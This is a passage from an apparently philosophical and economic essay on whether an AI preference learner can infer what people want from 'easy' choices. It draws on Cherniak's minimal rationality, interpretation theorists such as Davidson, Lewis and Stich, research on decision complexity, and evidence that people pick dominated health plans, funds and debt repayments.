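We can apply Cherniak's condition to the odd accounts of Ruth from the previous section. The indifferent planner fails because the condition covers what she would do if her wants were different, and that planner would have her act the same way regardless. The anti-greedy pair also fails, since on that account everything she does is the opposite of what she wants. The greedy pair passes fully because it makes her want whatever she did. On the sensible account with both signs flipped, she wanted salad and the expensive fund. She got the fund but not the salad, which is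 some but not all of what she wanted, so the condition doesn't clearly exclude that account either.

### Easy inferences and hard ones

To predict anyone in detail, an observer has to know which inferences the person will make. Cherniak thinks we all have a rough theory of this, which he calls a theory of feasible inferences. It ranks inferences by how hard they are for the person, who is more likely to make the easier ones.

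Suppose Ruth believes that any fund charging more than 1% is a bad buy, and that the fund in front of her charges 1.5%. It follows in one step that this fund is a bad buy. Logicians call this step modus ponens, which means inferring "q" from "if p then q" and "p". If she has both beliefs in mind, wants a good pension and ticks the fund anyway, we start to doubt our description of what she believes and wants. Perhaps she misread the form, never believed the rule, or wants something we haven't thought of.

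Now suppose she knows only what the two funds charge and earn, and that she will hold her choice for forty years. The loss of about 40% follows from these facts, but to see it she has to do some arithmetic. She must divide 0.985 by 0.998, the fractions of her money left after a year's charges, and raise the result to the fortieth power, which gives about 0.59. If she doesn't manage it, nobody concludes that she lacks those beliefs or doesn't want the money.

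Some made-up probabilities show how this difference affects the evidence. Suppose Ruth either wants low charges or doesn't care about them. On a form with only two funds, she picks the cheaper one 99% of the time if she wants low charges and 50% of the time if she doesn't care. Picking the expensive one therefore divides the odds that she wants low charges by 50. On a form with forty funds and the charges buried in footnotes, she picks the cheapest 5% of the time if she wants low charges and 2.5% of the time if she doesn't care and picks at random. Missing it barely changes the odds, multiplying them by 0.95/0.975, or about 0.97.

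This is the closest basis philosophy offers for treating easy decisions as evidence of what people want. Cherniak holds that failing at something practically impossible doesn't count against having a belief or desire, provided the person gets enough of the easier things right. But the same numbers undercut the premise that hard choices carry no usable evidence, because if Ruth does find the cheapest of the forty funds, the odds that she wanted it double. The feasibility ordering is a reason to discount failures on hard tasks, but successes on them can still be informative.

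### What the person has in mind

The difficulty of an inference also depends on whether its premises are in mind at the same time. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) builds on psychologists' distinction between working memory, which holds about six items, and a vast long-term store whose contents are mostly inactive. Beliefs can combine to produce a conclusion or an action only while they are in working memory.

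This explains some very stupid mistakes. A man who knows that flames ignite petrol strikes a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. In Cherniak's account, he has filed the match under ways of lighting things up and the danger under ways of starting fires, so he doesn't connect the two beliefs. If we said that he stopped believing at that moment that matches have flames, we would also have to say that people keep changing their minds, because they alternate all the time between acting on a belief and forgetting it.

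Storing beliefs separately is also worthwhile, even though people miss some connections between them as a result. As Cherniak puts it, "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." Memory has to be divided by subject because searching everything a person knows would take far too long.

He concludes that there are two standards of rationality, a strict one for beliefs a person is thinking about and a looser one for the rest. Ruth may have read an article about fund charges last year and fully agreed with it. If it didn't come to mind when she filled in the form, ticking the expensive fund is weak evidence against her caring about charges. If the article was open on the desk, the tick is much stronger evidence. A learner that sees only the options on the form can't tell these cases apart.

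It might be able to change the situation, though. The psychologist W. J. McGuire found that just asking people to state their related beliefs made those beliefs more consistent, which he called the Socratic effect. Putting the charges next to each other on the form could have a similar effect on Ruth.

### How much rationality other interpreters demand

Cherniak was arguing against philosophers who required more rationality of an agent. Their tradition starts with W. V. Quine's principle of charity, under which a good translation of someone's words should not imply that they deny the laws of logic. Donald Davidson extended this principle to beliefs and desires generally. He doubted that we could say what would convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at once. Davidson held that coherence is a condition of having a mind, and that no experiment could show that people mostly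 lack it.

It is less clear how much coherence he required. At one point he asks for only "a large degree", but Cherniak takes the example to mean that preferences must never be circular. Cherniak thinks people do sometimes have circular preferences, and his account of memory explains how. Ruth, for instance, may never consider the three comparisons together.

In his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, wants and means. We would then have even more information than Christiano gives his learner. Lewis requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and that they be roughly the ones we would have had in his place, including the mistakes we would have made. We choose the interpretation that fits these constraints best overall, so Karl can sometimes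 fall short of them. Lewis treats the constraints as part of our concept of a person.

Unlike Cherniak's condition, Lewis's constraints also count against the interpretation that Ruth is perfectly rational and loves paying charges, because they restrict what Karl may want as well as how well he pursues it.

Under Richard Grandy's principle of humanity, from 1973, an interpreter should attribute to a person connections among beliefs, desires and surroundings that are as similar as possible to our own. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and remarks that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water and isn't a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who wanted to make Paul's remark true would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy takes him to mean the man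 in view and lets him be wrong, because any of us would make that mistake. His reason is that we predict other people partly by imagining ourselves in their position, which doesn't work if we have described them as too unlike us.

Daniel Dennett requires the most rationality in theory, but treats it more as an assumption to be tested. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards something means working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. His usual example is a chess computer, whose next move we can often predict by looking for a good one. The stance is appropriate if its predictions succeed. When they fail, we can instead base predictions on how the thing is designed.

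Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends a related strategy in cognitive science, in which modellers start by assuming optimal behaviour and then relax that assumption wherever people depart from it. He argues for this order because models that assume more rationality are easier to falsify. This advice helps a preference learner less, because the learner can revise the reward function whenever behaviour looks irrational.

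*Rationality and Charity* (1983) distinguishes five strengths of the principle of charity, from advice to be cautious about calling people irrational to a ban on ever doing so. It argues that the stronger versions make it harder to understand people's behaviour and to improve it.

### Stich's objections

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected to the ideal standard for reasons close to Cherniak's, but went further and dropped it altogether. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the person knows or wants, and question the person's rationality only later. Stich's first thought, however, is that the boy isn't good at sums yet. A preference learner that assumed perfect choice would have to follow Dennett's order and infer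 that the boy wanted the two cents or thought a quarter was worth 23 cents.

Stich then contrasts two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to halt an operation that led to an explosion. His data implied that it was dangerous, but deriving this required a theorem that nobody proved until six months later. Otto had memorised the instruction to order an evacuation if the red light flashed, saw it flash, and did nothing. We excuse Oscar at once. If Otto says that he was paying attention and it just never occurred to him to order the evacuation, we suspect a hidden motive.

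This looks like Cherniak's feasibility ordering, but Stich explains it differently. He argues that we measure people against ourselves when we attribute beliefs to them. We can imagine ourselves missing Oscar's theorem, but not Otto's light. The more someone's pattern of inference differs from ours, the harder it is to say what that person believes.

Stich makes a similar complaint about Dennett's theory, which attributes to people the desires they ought to have. He describes a man who knows he has a severe allergy to chocolate, stares at a chocolate bar for a minute, then buys it and eats it. The man wanted the chocolate, even though that was irrational. A collector who gives up his holiday to hunt for a desert spider isn't irrational, but it's hard to argue that he ought to want the spider.

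Dennett had anticipated the suggestion that a theory of belief should allow for some error. He compared it to adding a rule to chess under which a game with up to k illegal moves still counts as legal. Any particular k would need a justification, and Cherniak replies that the subject's psychology provides one, including how their memory works and which inferences they find hard. This is a fair answer for people, whose psychology we can study, but it means that the minimum standard of rationality differs between kinds of creature. Dennett later accepted that we use many learned generalisations about human lapses, but insisted that they rest on a framework of ideal rationality.

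Stich's alternative is also incomplete for a preference learner. We may be able to use the boy's similarity to ourselves to decide which beliefs and wants to attribute to him, but we need arithmetic to know that he gave the wrong change. An error model of the kind Christiano asked for needs a standard of correctness like this as well as an account of what is normal for humans.

Philosophy doesn't guarantee that people decide rationally, and *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) gives a reason to doubt that evolution does, even for quick and instinctive decisions. John Garcia and colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one such episode the rats strongly avoided the flavour, although the food or water hadn't caused the illness. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as twelve hours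 after the meal. Stich suspects that the rule of avoiding flavours that preceded an illness also misleads rats in the wild, where many illnesses don't come from food. The rule can still help rats survive, since skipping a harmless meal does little harm and eating poison may kill them. So even an effortless decision can rest on a mistake that natural selection has favoured.

### A creature that gets the hard things right

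Does a creature have beliefs at all if it can prove difficult theorems on demand but can't draw a simple conclusion from two things it believes? For example, it might believe that the landlord will be angry if it plays the trumpet, and that it is playing the trumpet, yet be unable to conclude that the landlord will be angry, even with both beliefs in mind.

Cherniak's companion paper, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), implies that an agent could prove difficult theorems yet fail at simple inferences such as modus ponens. An agent must be able to make some inferences, but there is no particular inference that every agent must be able to make, and very little of the human ordering of difficulty has to hold for other minds. However, long proofs usually consist of short steps, many of them modus ponens, so such an agent must either prove its theorems another way or be able to use modus ponens in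 proofs but not in everyday matters.

The second possibility is less strange than it sounds, because people's logical skill also depends heavily on subject matter. Stich describes experiments by P. C. Wason and P. N. Johnson-Laird in which people saw four partly hidden cards and had to say which ones to uncover to test an "if … then" rule. Only 5 of 128 university students solved an abstract version about shapes, but 22 of 24 people solved a version in which the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp. So the logical form of a problem isn't enough to determine its place in a feasibility ordering.

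By Stich's own account, we would struggle to say what the trumpet player believed, because its inferences are so unlike ours. A learner that deals only with people can leave this disagreement unsettled, but it must still consider the flipped version of Ruth, who wanted salad and the expensive fund. This Ruth chose wrongly at lunch, where choosing was easy, yet picked exactly the fund she wanted from a list of forty. She is a human version of the reversed creature. She meets Cherniak's general condition, and only the further claim that people find choosing lunch easier than filling in pension forms counts against her.

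That claim is empirical, and it is hard to establish independently. Psychologists usually rank problems by how often people get them wrong, reasonably assuming that people are trying to get them right. Suppose instead that everyone in the card experiments was trying to answer incorrectly. Then 123 of the 128 students succeeded on the abstract version, but only 2 of 24 people succeeded with the envelopes. Reversing the assumed goal also reverses the order of difficulty, so error rates alone can't rule out the flipped Ruth. A learner must either measure difficulty without counting errors or assume that people usually get simple problems right.

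### Whether a learner can use "some, but not all"

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that Cherniak's conditions are too weak to describe an agent at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates the worry with someone who technically satisfies the consistency condition by removing a few inconsistent beliefs, but only on Tuesdays.

We can calculate how little the general condition tells a preference learner. Suppose Ruth makes twenty separate choices between two options and strictly prefers one option in each pair. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of preference. Knowing that she got some of the choices right rules out only the pattern in which she got all twenty wrong. Requiring more right choices than wrong ones, a crude version of negative rationality, still leaves 431,910 patterns. If the learner knows which ten choices were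 easy and trusts those ten completely, only 1,024 remain. Almost all of this narrowing comes from the list of easy choices, which the general condition doesn't provide.

Cherniak accepts that his condition is vague and thinks this is often an advantage. We can use it without precise knowledge, just as we can warn someone not to sit on an antique chair without knowing what weight would break it. He expects observers to apply the condition probabilistically, using background knowledge of memory and reasoning. A learner could do that too, but it would need actual error rates at different levels of difficulty, and Cherniak only ranks the levels.

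Cherniak also distinguishes what people must do from what they ought to do. A person who is rational in the practical sense makes every inference that is both feasible and apparently useful. To have beliefs at all, a person needs to make only some of those inferences, and Cherniak stresses that people sometimes forget even the most obvious ones. The easy-choice assumption treats the more demanding standard as a description of how people behave. Cherniak's argument supports the claim that Ruth gets a fair number of easy things right, but it doesn't guarantee that she gets any particular lunch choice right.

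Most of his examples concern reasoning, but in one way they plainly apply to choosing too, since his basic condition is about actions and he derives the condition on inference from it. He counts a small child who acts on a want, without putting anything into words, as having concluded that the action is desirable. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues similarly that an animal can have reasons for acting that it has no concepts for, which shows when it tries one means to an end, fails and tries another. The formal requirements on reasoning and choosing also match. *Abstract Rationality* points out that modus ponens and the rule against circular preferences share a structure, since in both cases holding certain attitudes commits a person to holding another.

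An observer can use logic to check an inference without knowing anything about the person who made it, but can't use logic alone to tell whether Ruth's choice of lunch was a mistake. Circular preferences do reveal a mistake. If Ruth picks soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup, and her tastes haven't changed, at least one of the three choices doesn't match a stable ranking, but logic doesn't identify which.

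A choice is easiest to check for mistakes when one option is dominated, meaning that it is worse than another in some respect that matters and better in none. If two funds differ only in their charges, an observer can judge whether Ruth chose correctly knowing only that she prefers more money to less. This still assumes something about what she wants, but far less than the learner would need to assume to judge her choice of lunch.

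## What makes a decision easy

When two funds differ only in their charges, the choice is easy because the cheaper one dominates. Ruth's choice between soup and salad at lunch is also easy, but neither option dominates, since soup is warmer and salad is fresher. A decision can be easy in at least six senses, and measuring some of them requires a learner to know more about the person.

| What "easy" can mean | How to measure it | Does this require the person's preferences? |
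|---|---|---|
| One option is worth much more to the person | Subtract one value from the other | Yes |
| The decision takes few or simple calculations | Score visible features, such as the number of possible outcomes | No, unless the score counts only features that matter to the person |
| One option dominates the other | Compare the options respect by respect | Only which direction is better in each respect |
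| The person is confident | Ask | No |
| The answer is fast or repeatable | Time the choice, or ask again | No |
| The options can be compared at all | Improve one slightly and see whether the person now prefers it | Yes |

### A large gap and a hard calculation

*Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023) compares two choices between a sure payment and a lottery. In the first, the sure payment is $26, and the lottery pays $8 with probability 75% and $52 with probability 25%. The lottery pays $19 on average, so the sure payment is better by $7 for someone who cares only about the average. In the second, the sure payment is $25, and the lottery pays $18 with probability 99% and $33 with probability 1%, so the sure payment is better by $6.85. Although these gaps are nearly equal, 42% of people chose the lottery in the first choice and only 9% did in the second, so how easy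 a decision is depends on more than the size of the gap.

Some of the 42% may have wanted a chance at $52. A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula with a fixed b has to attribute the whole difference to what people want. It would infer from these percentages that the gap in value is about seven times as large in the $25 problem as in the $26 problem.

The calculations are very different, though. The lottery in the $25 problem is worth roughly $18, which is plainly less than $25. In the $26 problem, the lottery pays $18 less than the sure payment three-quarters of the time and $26 more the rest of the time, and people have to weigh one against the other. Enke and Shubatt measure this conflict by averaging the sizes of the differences, which gives 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 26 = $20, and then subtracting the $7 gap. They call the remaining $13 excess dissimilarity. In the $25 problem it is only 16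 cents. (If both options are lotteries, they first line up the outcomes from worst to best.)

So the $26 problem is easy if ease means a large gap in value, but hard if ease means a simple calculation. Conversely, a 50% chance of $10.10 is worth only five cents more on average than a 50% chance of $10, but nobody needs arithmetic to choose between them.

### An index built from problems with right answers

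Enke and Shubatt wanted to find out which features make lottery problems hard. To measure errors, they needed questions with correct answers, so they asked 1,148 people which lottery would pay more on average if a computer ran it 100,000 times. Participants could win $10 for a correct answer but never received a lottery's payout, so their taste for risk gave them no reason to answer wrongly. Across 2,220 problems, the average error rate was 27%.

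They then predicted each problem's error rate from its visible features and used that prediction as their index of complexity. People made more errors when excess dissimilarity was high, payouts were large, there were many possible outcomes, losses were involved or a probability was itself uncertain. People made fewer errors when one lottery dominated or the gap in average payouts was large. Excess dissimilarity alone accounted for more than three times as much of the predictable variation as the gap did.

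Next they applied the index to about one million choices across some 11,000 problems, in which people picked the lottery they wanted. Most of the data came from Peterson and colleagues, whose participants faced each problem five times in a row. The index correlated at 0.56 with the share of people who changed their answer at least once. From the least to the most complex problems, that share rose by 35 percentage points, and the share of choices for the lottery with the lower average payout rose by 39 points. Controlling for the gap in average payouts hardly changed either pattern.

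The index also explained more than closeness to indifference did. Enke and Shubatt estimated that closeness with prospect theory, a standard model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Complexity accounted for 30% of the variation between problems in how inconsistently people chose, and closeness to indifference accounted for 3%. For choices that went against the prospect-theory prediction, the figures were 36% and 20%.

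A preference learner can easily mistake the difficulty of a decision for a person's taste. Enke and Shubatt looked at choices between a lottery and a sure payment, with no possible losses. They fitted a model in which an amount x is worth x to the power α, so that α below 1 means a dislike of risk. They estimated α at 0.77 when the lottery had the higher average payout, and at 1.04, a slight liking for risk, when it had the lower one. They argue that difficulty pushes choices towards 50–50, so people pass up too many good lotteries and accept too many bad ones. A learner with a fixed b would therefore infer different attitudes to risk depending on which problems it saw.

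### From calculation to preference

Finding the lottery with the higher average differs from finding the lottery one prefers. To apply the index from the first task to the second, Enke and Shubatt assume that problems with a higher error rate in the calculation task also have a higher error rate in real choices. This can hold even if people care about risk and one task is harder than the other.

Their evidence for this is indirect. In a separate experiment, 250 people chose lotteries for themselves and said how certain they were that they had picked the one they preferred. The index correlated at 0.49 with their average uncertainty. This is encouraging, but their uncertainty reflects how hard the choices felt, and no one could check how often these people chose against their own preferences.

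The assumption could fail for someone who never gambles and so takes the $26 immediately, however complicated the lottery is. It could also fail when the difficulty lies in the person's tastes. If Ruth has to choose between a certain small pension and a 50% chance of one twice as large, the averages are equal and take a second to work out, but she may spend a week deciding how much risk she can bear. The index also doesn't cover choices like soup or salad, which have no average payouts.

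Complexity can be measured without relying on errors. In *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, Principi (2026) treats a guaranteed outcome as the simplest possible lottery, and measures a lottery's complexity as the average distance between its outcomes and the single outcome that best summarises them. An even chance of winning or losing $100 scores 100. A lottery with a hundred equally likely payoffs spread between a loss of 50 cents and a gain of 50 cents scores only about 0.25, although counting outcomes would rank it as far more complex. The measure of distance depends on the person, but Principi shows how to recover it from how the person ranks lotteries by complexity, without knowing which ones they prefer.

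In Principi's model of choice, people can also dislike complexity for its own sake. A learner would then have to decide whether someone who avoids a complicated lottery dislikes complexity or is guarding against mistakes. Enke and Shubatt found little sign of such a dislike in their data. People chose complicated lotteries over sure payments less often than they chose simple ones when the lottery was good, but more often when it was bad.

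### Which considerations matter

The number of features in a problem can overstate its difficulty, because some hardly affect the answer. Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, model thinking as a kind of production, in which people divide limited mental effort among the parts of a problem. Each part has an importance share, which is the fraction of the variation in the best action that comes from that part. If all the parts are equally hard to think about, complexity is proportional to an effective number of parts. For one setting of the model's parameter, this is

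effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … )

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares. Suppose Ruth's pension decision has five parts. If each has a share of 20%, the effective number is 5. If charges have a share of 80% and the other four have 5% each, it falls to about 1.5, because she can look at the charges and nearly ignore the rest.

But the shares depend on what she wants. If she cares mostly about avoiding arms manufacturers, charges no longer have a large share, and the same form has a different complexity. Gabaix and Graeber's extension to choices between separate options also depends on preferences. In it, a choice is easiest when one option already looks far better at first glance, so ease again depends on the gap in value.

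They also treat people as having to work out their own tastes. Most people would struggle to say how much less coffee they would drink if its price rose by 10%, although standard economics assumes that they know. A task about average payouts leaves out this source of difficulty too.

Gabaix and Graeber tested the theory on 194 people, who divided food-delivery vouchers between two dates under varying budgets and interest rates. Participants also compared pairs of problems and said which was harder. The model's complexity scores explained 79% of the variation in how hard the problems seemed, and people made larger errors on the problems it rated more complex. The researchers had to estimate each participant's tastes from other choices to measure those errors, but not to learn which problems felt harder.

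### Trade-offs and dominance

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, combine the gap in value with the conflict between an option's advantages and disadvantages. In their model, the ease of comparing two options x and y increases with the ratio

|value of x − value of y| / Σ |difference in value on each feature|

A customer who uses 10 gigabytes a month is choosing among three phone plans. Plan A costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, plan B costs $32 plus $1.60, and plan C costs $10.95 plus $4.45. Compared with C, plan A costs 5 cents more in fixed fees and saves $10 on data. The net saving is $9.95 and the differences add up to $10.05, so the ratio of the two is 0.99. Plan B costs $21.05 more than C in fixed fees and saves $28.50 on data. The net saving is $7.45 and the differences add up to $49.55, so the ratio is only 0.15 and B and C are much harder to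 compare.

In Shubatt and Yang's experiment, people chose plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so each of the 662 problems had a right answer. When a problem was repeated, people switched answers about 5% of the time if one plan nearly dominated, and more than four times as often at the lowest ratios. Errors, hesitation and self-reported uncertainty followed the same pattern. Shubatt and Yang knew the exact gap in value between the plans in every problem, and the pattern remained when they held that gap constant. This is better evidence than the lottery data that difficulty depends on more than how close the options are in value.

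However, a learner needs to know the person's values to compute the ratio. In the choice between $26 and the lottery, the ratio is 7/20 = 0.35 for someone who cares only about the average. For a cautious person who values each amount by its square root, it is 0.53. For a gambler who values each amount by its square, it is 0.05, and the lottery is the better option. The same choice is fairly easy for the cautious person and close to impossible for the gambler.

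A learner does not always need to know people's values in advance. In Shubatt and Yang's lottery data, the ratios computed for people indifferent to risk had a correlation of 0.98 with those computed from estimated preferences, so a rough guess about tastes was nearly good enough. They also prove that rich enough data on choices between pairs of options can determine both the values and how strongly the ratio affects choice. But the proof assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, so the learner still depends on that normative assumption.

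The ratio is easiest to compute when one option dominates. All the differences then favor that option, so their sum equals the gap and the ratio is 1, whatever weight the person puts on each feature.

People can still miss dominance, and Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their measure treats all cases of it as equally transparent. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter condition, obvious dominance. A strategy is obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, counting from the point where the two first differ. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding your true value is dominant but not obviously so, because a higher bid might win the item cheaply while an honest bid might win nothing. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder is left, staying in while the price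 is below your value is obviously dominant, because leaving gets you nothing and staying can't get you less. When Li ran both kinds of auction with participants who knew what the item was worth to them, they followed the dominant strategy more closely in the rising-price auction.

Ruth's funds show the same difference once returns are uncertain. The cheap fund beats the expensive one in both a boom and a crash, so it dominates. But the expensive fund does better in a boom than the cheap fund does in a crash, so Ruth has to compare the two in the same market to see that the cheap one is better. A form that lists each fund's possible returns separately doesn't encourage that comparison.

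The way a question is put can also change its difficulty in other ways. A 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75 are both worth about $4.47 on average. Most people choose the likelier prize when offered the two directly, but they put a higher cash value on the long shot. Shubatt and Yang's explanation is that long shots are hard to compare with cash, and this difficulty pulls people's valuations towards the middle of the list of prices they see. When people were instead asked to name an equally good chance of winning $24, they valued the likelier prize more highly. They were also 56% more uncertain about long shots than about likely prizes when valuing them in cash, but 16% less uncertain when valuing them in chances of $24. The difficulty of valuing an option therefore depends on what it is compared with, and a learner that asks "how much would you pay for this?" may make a simple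 choice difficult.

### Confidence, repetition and speed

A learner can ask Ruth how sure she is without knowing her tastes. Her answer is a useful but imperfect sign of how easy the decision is. In Enke and Shubatt's calculation task, people were less sure on the problems that people more often got wrong, but they put their chance of being wrong at 18% on average when it was 27%.

Repeating a question also requires no assumptions about Ruth's tastes, but she may make the same mistake each time. Given the same pension form again, she would probably tick the same familiar name. If her answer changes, she may simply not care which option she gets, as with two identical tins of soup.

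Response times can do more, because they can replace an assumption about noise. Suppose Ruth orders soup at 60 of a hundred lunches and salad at the other 40. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that this majority doesn't show that she prefers soup. Perhaps soup seems better by 1 on the 60 days she orders it, and salad seems better by 3 on the other 40. Salad is then ahead by 0.6 on average, and models of this kind count the average as her preference. Her orders can't rule this out, because they don't show how large the difference seemed each day.

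The time she takes might exclude it, if people decide faster when the difference seems larger. The salad orders should then have been the quick ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let p be the share of choices that went to soup, and let F(t) be the share of the choices of each dish that she made within t seconds. If

F_salad(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F_soup(t) for every t

then soup is worth at least as much to her as salad, whatever shape the noise has. In other words, whatever time limit we pick, she must have made at least as many soup choices as salad choices within it. If 25 of her salad orders took under two seconds but only 20 of her soup orders did, the condition fails and the learner can conclude nothing from it.

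If the noise is also assumed to be symmetric, response times can even reveal preferences between options the person has never faced together. If Ruth picks pasta over soup slowly and pasta over salad quickly, soup must be closer to pasta in value, so she prefers soup to salad. Because real response times vary, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out which point in each pair's distribution of times to compare. This point depends on how often she chose pasta in that pair and is not the average.

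All this depends on people answering faster when the difference between options is larger. A lot of evidence supports this in tasks with a right answer, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, and some supports it in choices where researchers estimated people's values. But Ruth filled in her pension form quickly because she stopped reading. Gabaix and Graeber's model allows for this, since under some settings people put less effort into more complex problems. In their voucher experiment people took longer over complex problems, but those participants had agreed to spend twenty minutes on the task.

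An observer also can't use speed to detect the flipped version of Ruth, who ordered soup but wanted salad. If she always picked the dish that seemed worse, she could still choose faster when the difference between the dishes was larger. The method of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues removes the need to know the shape of the noise, but it still assumes that at each lunch she picks what seems better at the time.

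### When neither option is better

Some decisions remain hard after all the calculations are done. Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) treats the two options as incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Even if the student could foresee what he would achieve in the war and how his mother would fare without him, he might find neither option better.

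The small-improvement test is the usual way to identify a hard choice. Suppose the student learns he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. If the two options had been equal, this should make him prefer to join. If he understands the improvement and still has no preference, they weren't equal. Wang quotes the philosopher Chang, who calls hard choices "a distinct phenomenon" from both uncertainty and incomparability. In her view, such options can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. A minority of philosophers think one option is in fact better and the student just can't tell which.

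This test is hard to run on choices alone. The learner needs evidence that the student prefers the improved option to the original and that he has no preference between the improved option and the other one. But if he must choose, he will pick one even without a preference. Suppose he would join the Free French half the time, and 51% of the time after the improvement. A learner using the Boltzmann formula would infer that the two options have nearly equal value. People who fail to notice small improvements would make much the same choices.

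People also don't always hesitate over choices that are hard in this way. Wang's everyday example is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, when one is cheaper and the other has better architecture. The two options may be incommensurable, but it's perfectly reasonable to decide by tossing a coin.

### Which signs escape the circle

A learner can score a problem's visible features, time a person's choice, offer the same choice again or ask how confident the person is, all without knowing what the person prefers. But checking whether these signs pick out the decisions people get right requires knowing the right answers, which depend on their preferences. Researchers avoid this circularity by setting the right answers themselves, such as the higher average payout or the cheaper phone plan. They then have to assume that whatever makes those problems hard also makes it hard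 for people to find what they want.

The premise that a learner can recognise ease without knowing the preference therefore holds only with that assumption. It fails if ease means that the options differ greatly in value, or that they can be compared at all. Dominance requires the learner to know the least, only which direction is better in each respect, but it covers few of the decisions people find easy and doesn't cover Ruth's lunch.

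For lunch, the learner must rely on speed, repetition and confidence to judge how easy the choice was, but the pension form shows that these signs can mislead on their own. Ruth ticked her fund quickly, would probably tick it again, and may have felt quite sure of it. The form's visible features reveal the difficulty. In a small set of problems with three to five lotteries, Enke and Shubatt found that errors rose strongly with the number of options, and Ruth's form had forty. Her quick answer is therefore better evidence that she stopped reading than that she found the choice easy.

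## Errors people make on simple choices

Even if a learner could recognise every easy decision, it could use them to learn what Ruth wants only if she always picks what she prefers in those decisions. Nobody can check this at lunch, but researchers can check it when one option dominates another, or when they pay participants by a fixed rule and so know which answer earns the most.

### Dominated options at work and at the bank

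*Choose to Lose* (Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor, 2017) studied 23,894 employees of an American firm who chose health plans from a large menu. The plans differed only in price and in how they split medical bills between employee and insurer. A deductible is the amount a patient pays each year before the insurer starts paying. Nearly every plan with a lower deductible was worse than an otherwise identical plan with a high one. For example, suppose cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 adds $600 to the yearly premium. An employee who chooses the lower deductible pays $600 to save at most $500, and so ends the year at least $100 worse off, whether healthy or ill.

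Most employees chose a dominated plan and overspent by 24% of their premiums. Most also failed to switch to a better plan the following year.

Bhargava and colleagues tested several explanations in experiments with hypothetical choices, and found that people chose dominated plans mostly because they didn't understand how health insurance works. The number of plans on offer was not the main cause, and neither was an informed dislike of high deductibles. Such a dislike could have justified some employees' choices, since someone with no savings might prefer a steady deduction from each month's pay to a sudden bill for $1,000, and low-income employees were in fact more likely to choose dominated plans. A learner that allowed for some noise but not for people misunderstanding insurance would probably conclude that the employees were extremely averse to the risk of large medical bills.

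The firm's menu was unusually large, but its pricing was not unusual. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, studied employers that offer both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. They estimate that at roughly half of these firms, the high-deductible plan is financially better across a wide range of medical needs, typically by more than $500 a year. This estimate shows how often employees face such a choice, but not how many choose the worse plan.

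Many workers also miss out on money that their employer would add to their pension if they saved more themselves. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) lists this alongside dominated health plans as another example of people forgoing money. A young worker could have a good reason, since pension savings are locked away for decades. *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, a 2011 paper by Choi, Laibson and Madrian, ruled out that reason by studying only employees over 59½ at seven companies, who could withdraw the money without penalty. At the average firm, 36% of them still saved too little to collect the full employer contribution, and they lost an average of 1.6% of their yearly pay. The researchers then sent some employees a survey that explained the free money. Those who completed it raised their saving by only 0.67% of income, too little to distinguish from chance.

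Repaying credit cards is an even simpler choice. Once someone with debt on two cards has made both minimum payments, any spare money should go to the card with the higher interest rate. *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?* (Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) examined linked records from a data set of 1.4 million British cardholders. People with two cards should have put about 97% of their repayments above the minimums on the higher-rate card, but they put just over half there. They did no better when more money was at stake. The simple rule that best described their behaviour was to split repayments in proportion to the balance on each card, and the same people kept doing this month after month.

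A learner that saw only these repayments would infer that people hardly mind paying interest. It might even predict the repayments easily, since the same rule fits many months.

### Index funds that differ only in fees

*Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* (Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2010) describes the experiment closest to Ruth's pension form. Participants, who included Wharton MBA students and Harvard undergraduates, read the prospectuses of four funds and divided $10,000 among them. All four funds tracked the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The experimenters later paid some participants according to how their portfolios performed, and nobody could use the funds' other services, such as financial advice. Fees were therefore the only good reason to prefer one fund to another.

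*Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?* reports an experiment in which the large majority of participants failed to minimise fees. The effort of finding the fees in the prospectuses explains only part of this. When the experimenters set the fees out clearly, participants moved money towards the cheaper funds, but over 80% still did not put everything in the cheapest. That figure exaggerates how badly people chose, because it includes anyone who split their money between the two cheapest funds.

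Participants instead favored funds with a high average yearly return since opening. The funds opened in different years, so this average mainly reflects which years of the stock market it covers. Participants who relied on it wanted high returns, as nearly everyone does, but had a false belief about how to get them.

People who chose high-fee funds also sensed that they were making a mistake. If Ruth felt the same unease when she ticked the familiar name, asking her about it would have given a learner some warning that her choice might be a mistake.

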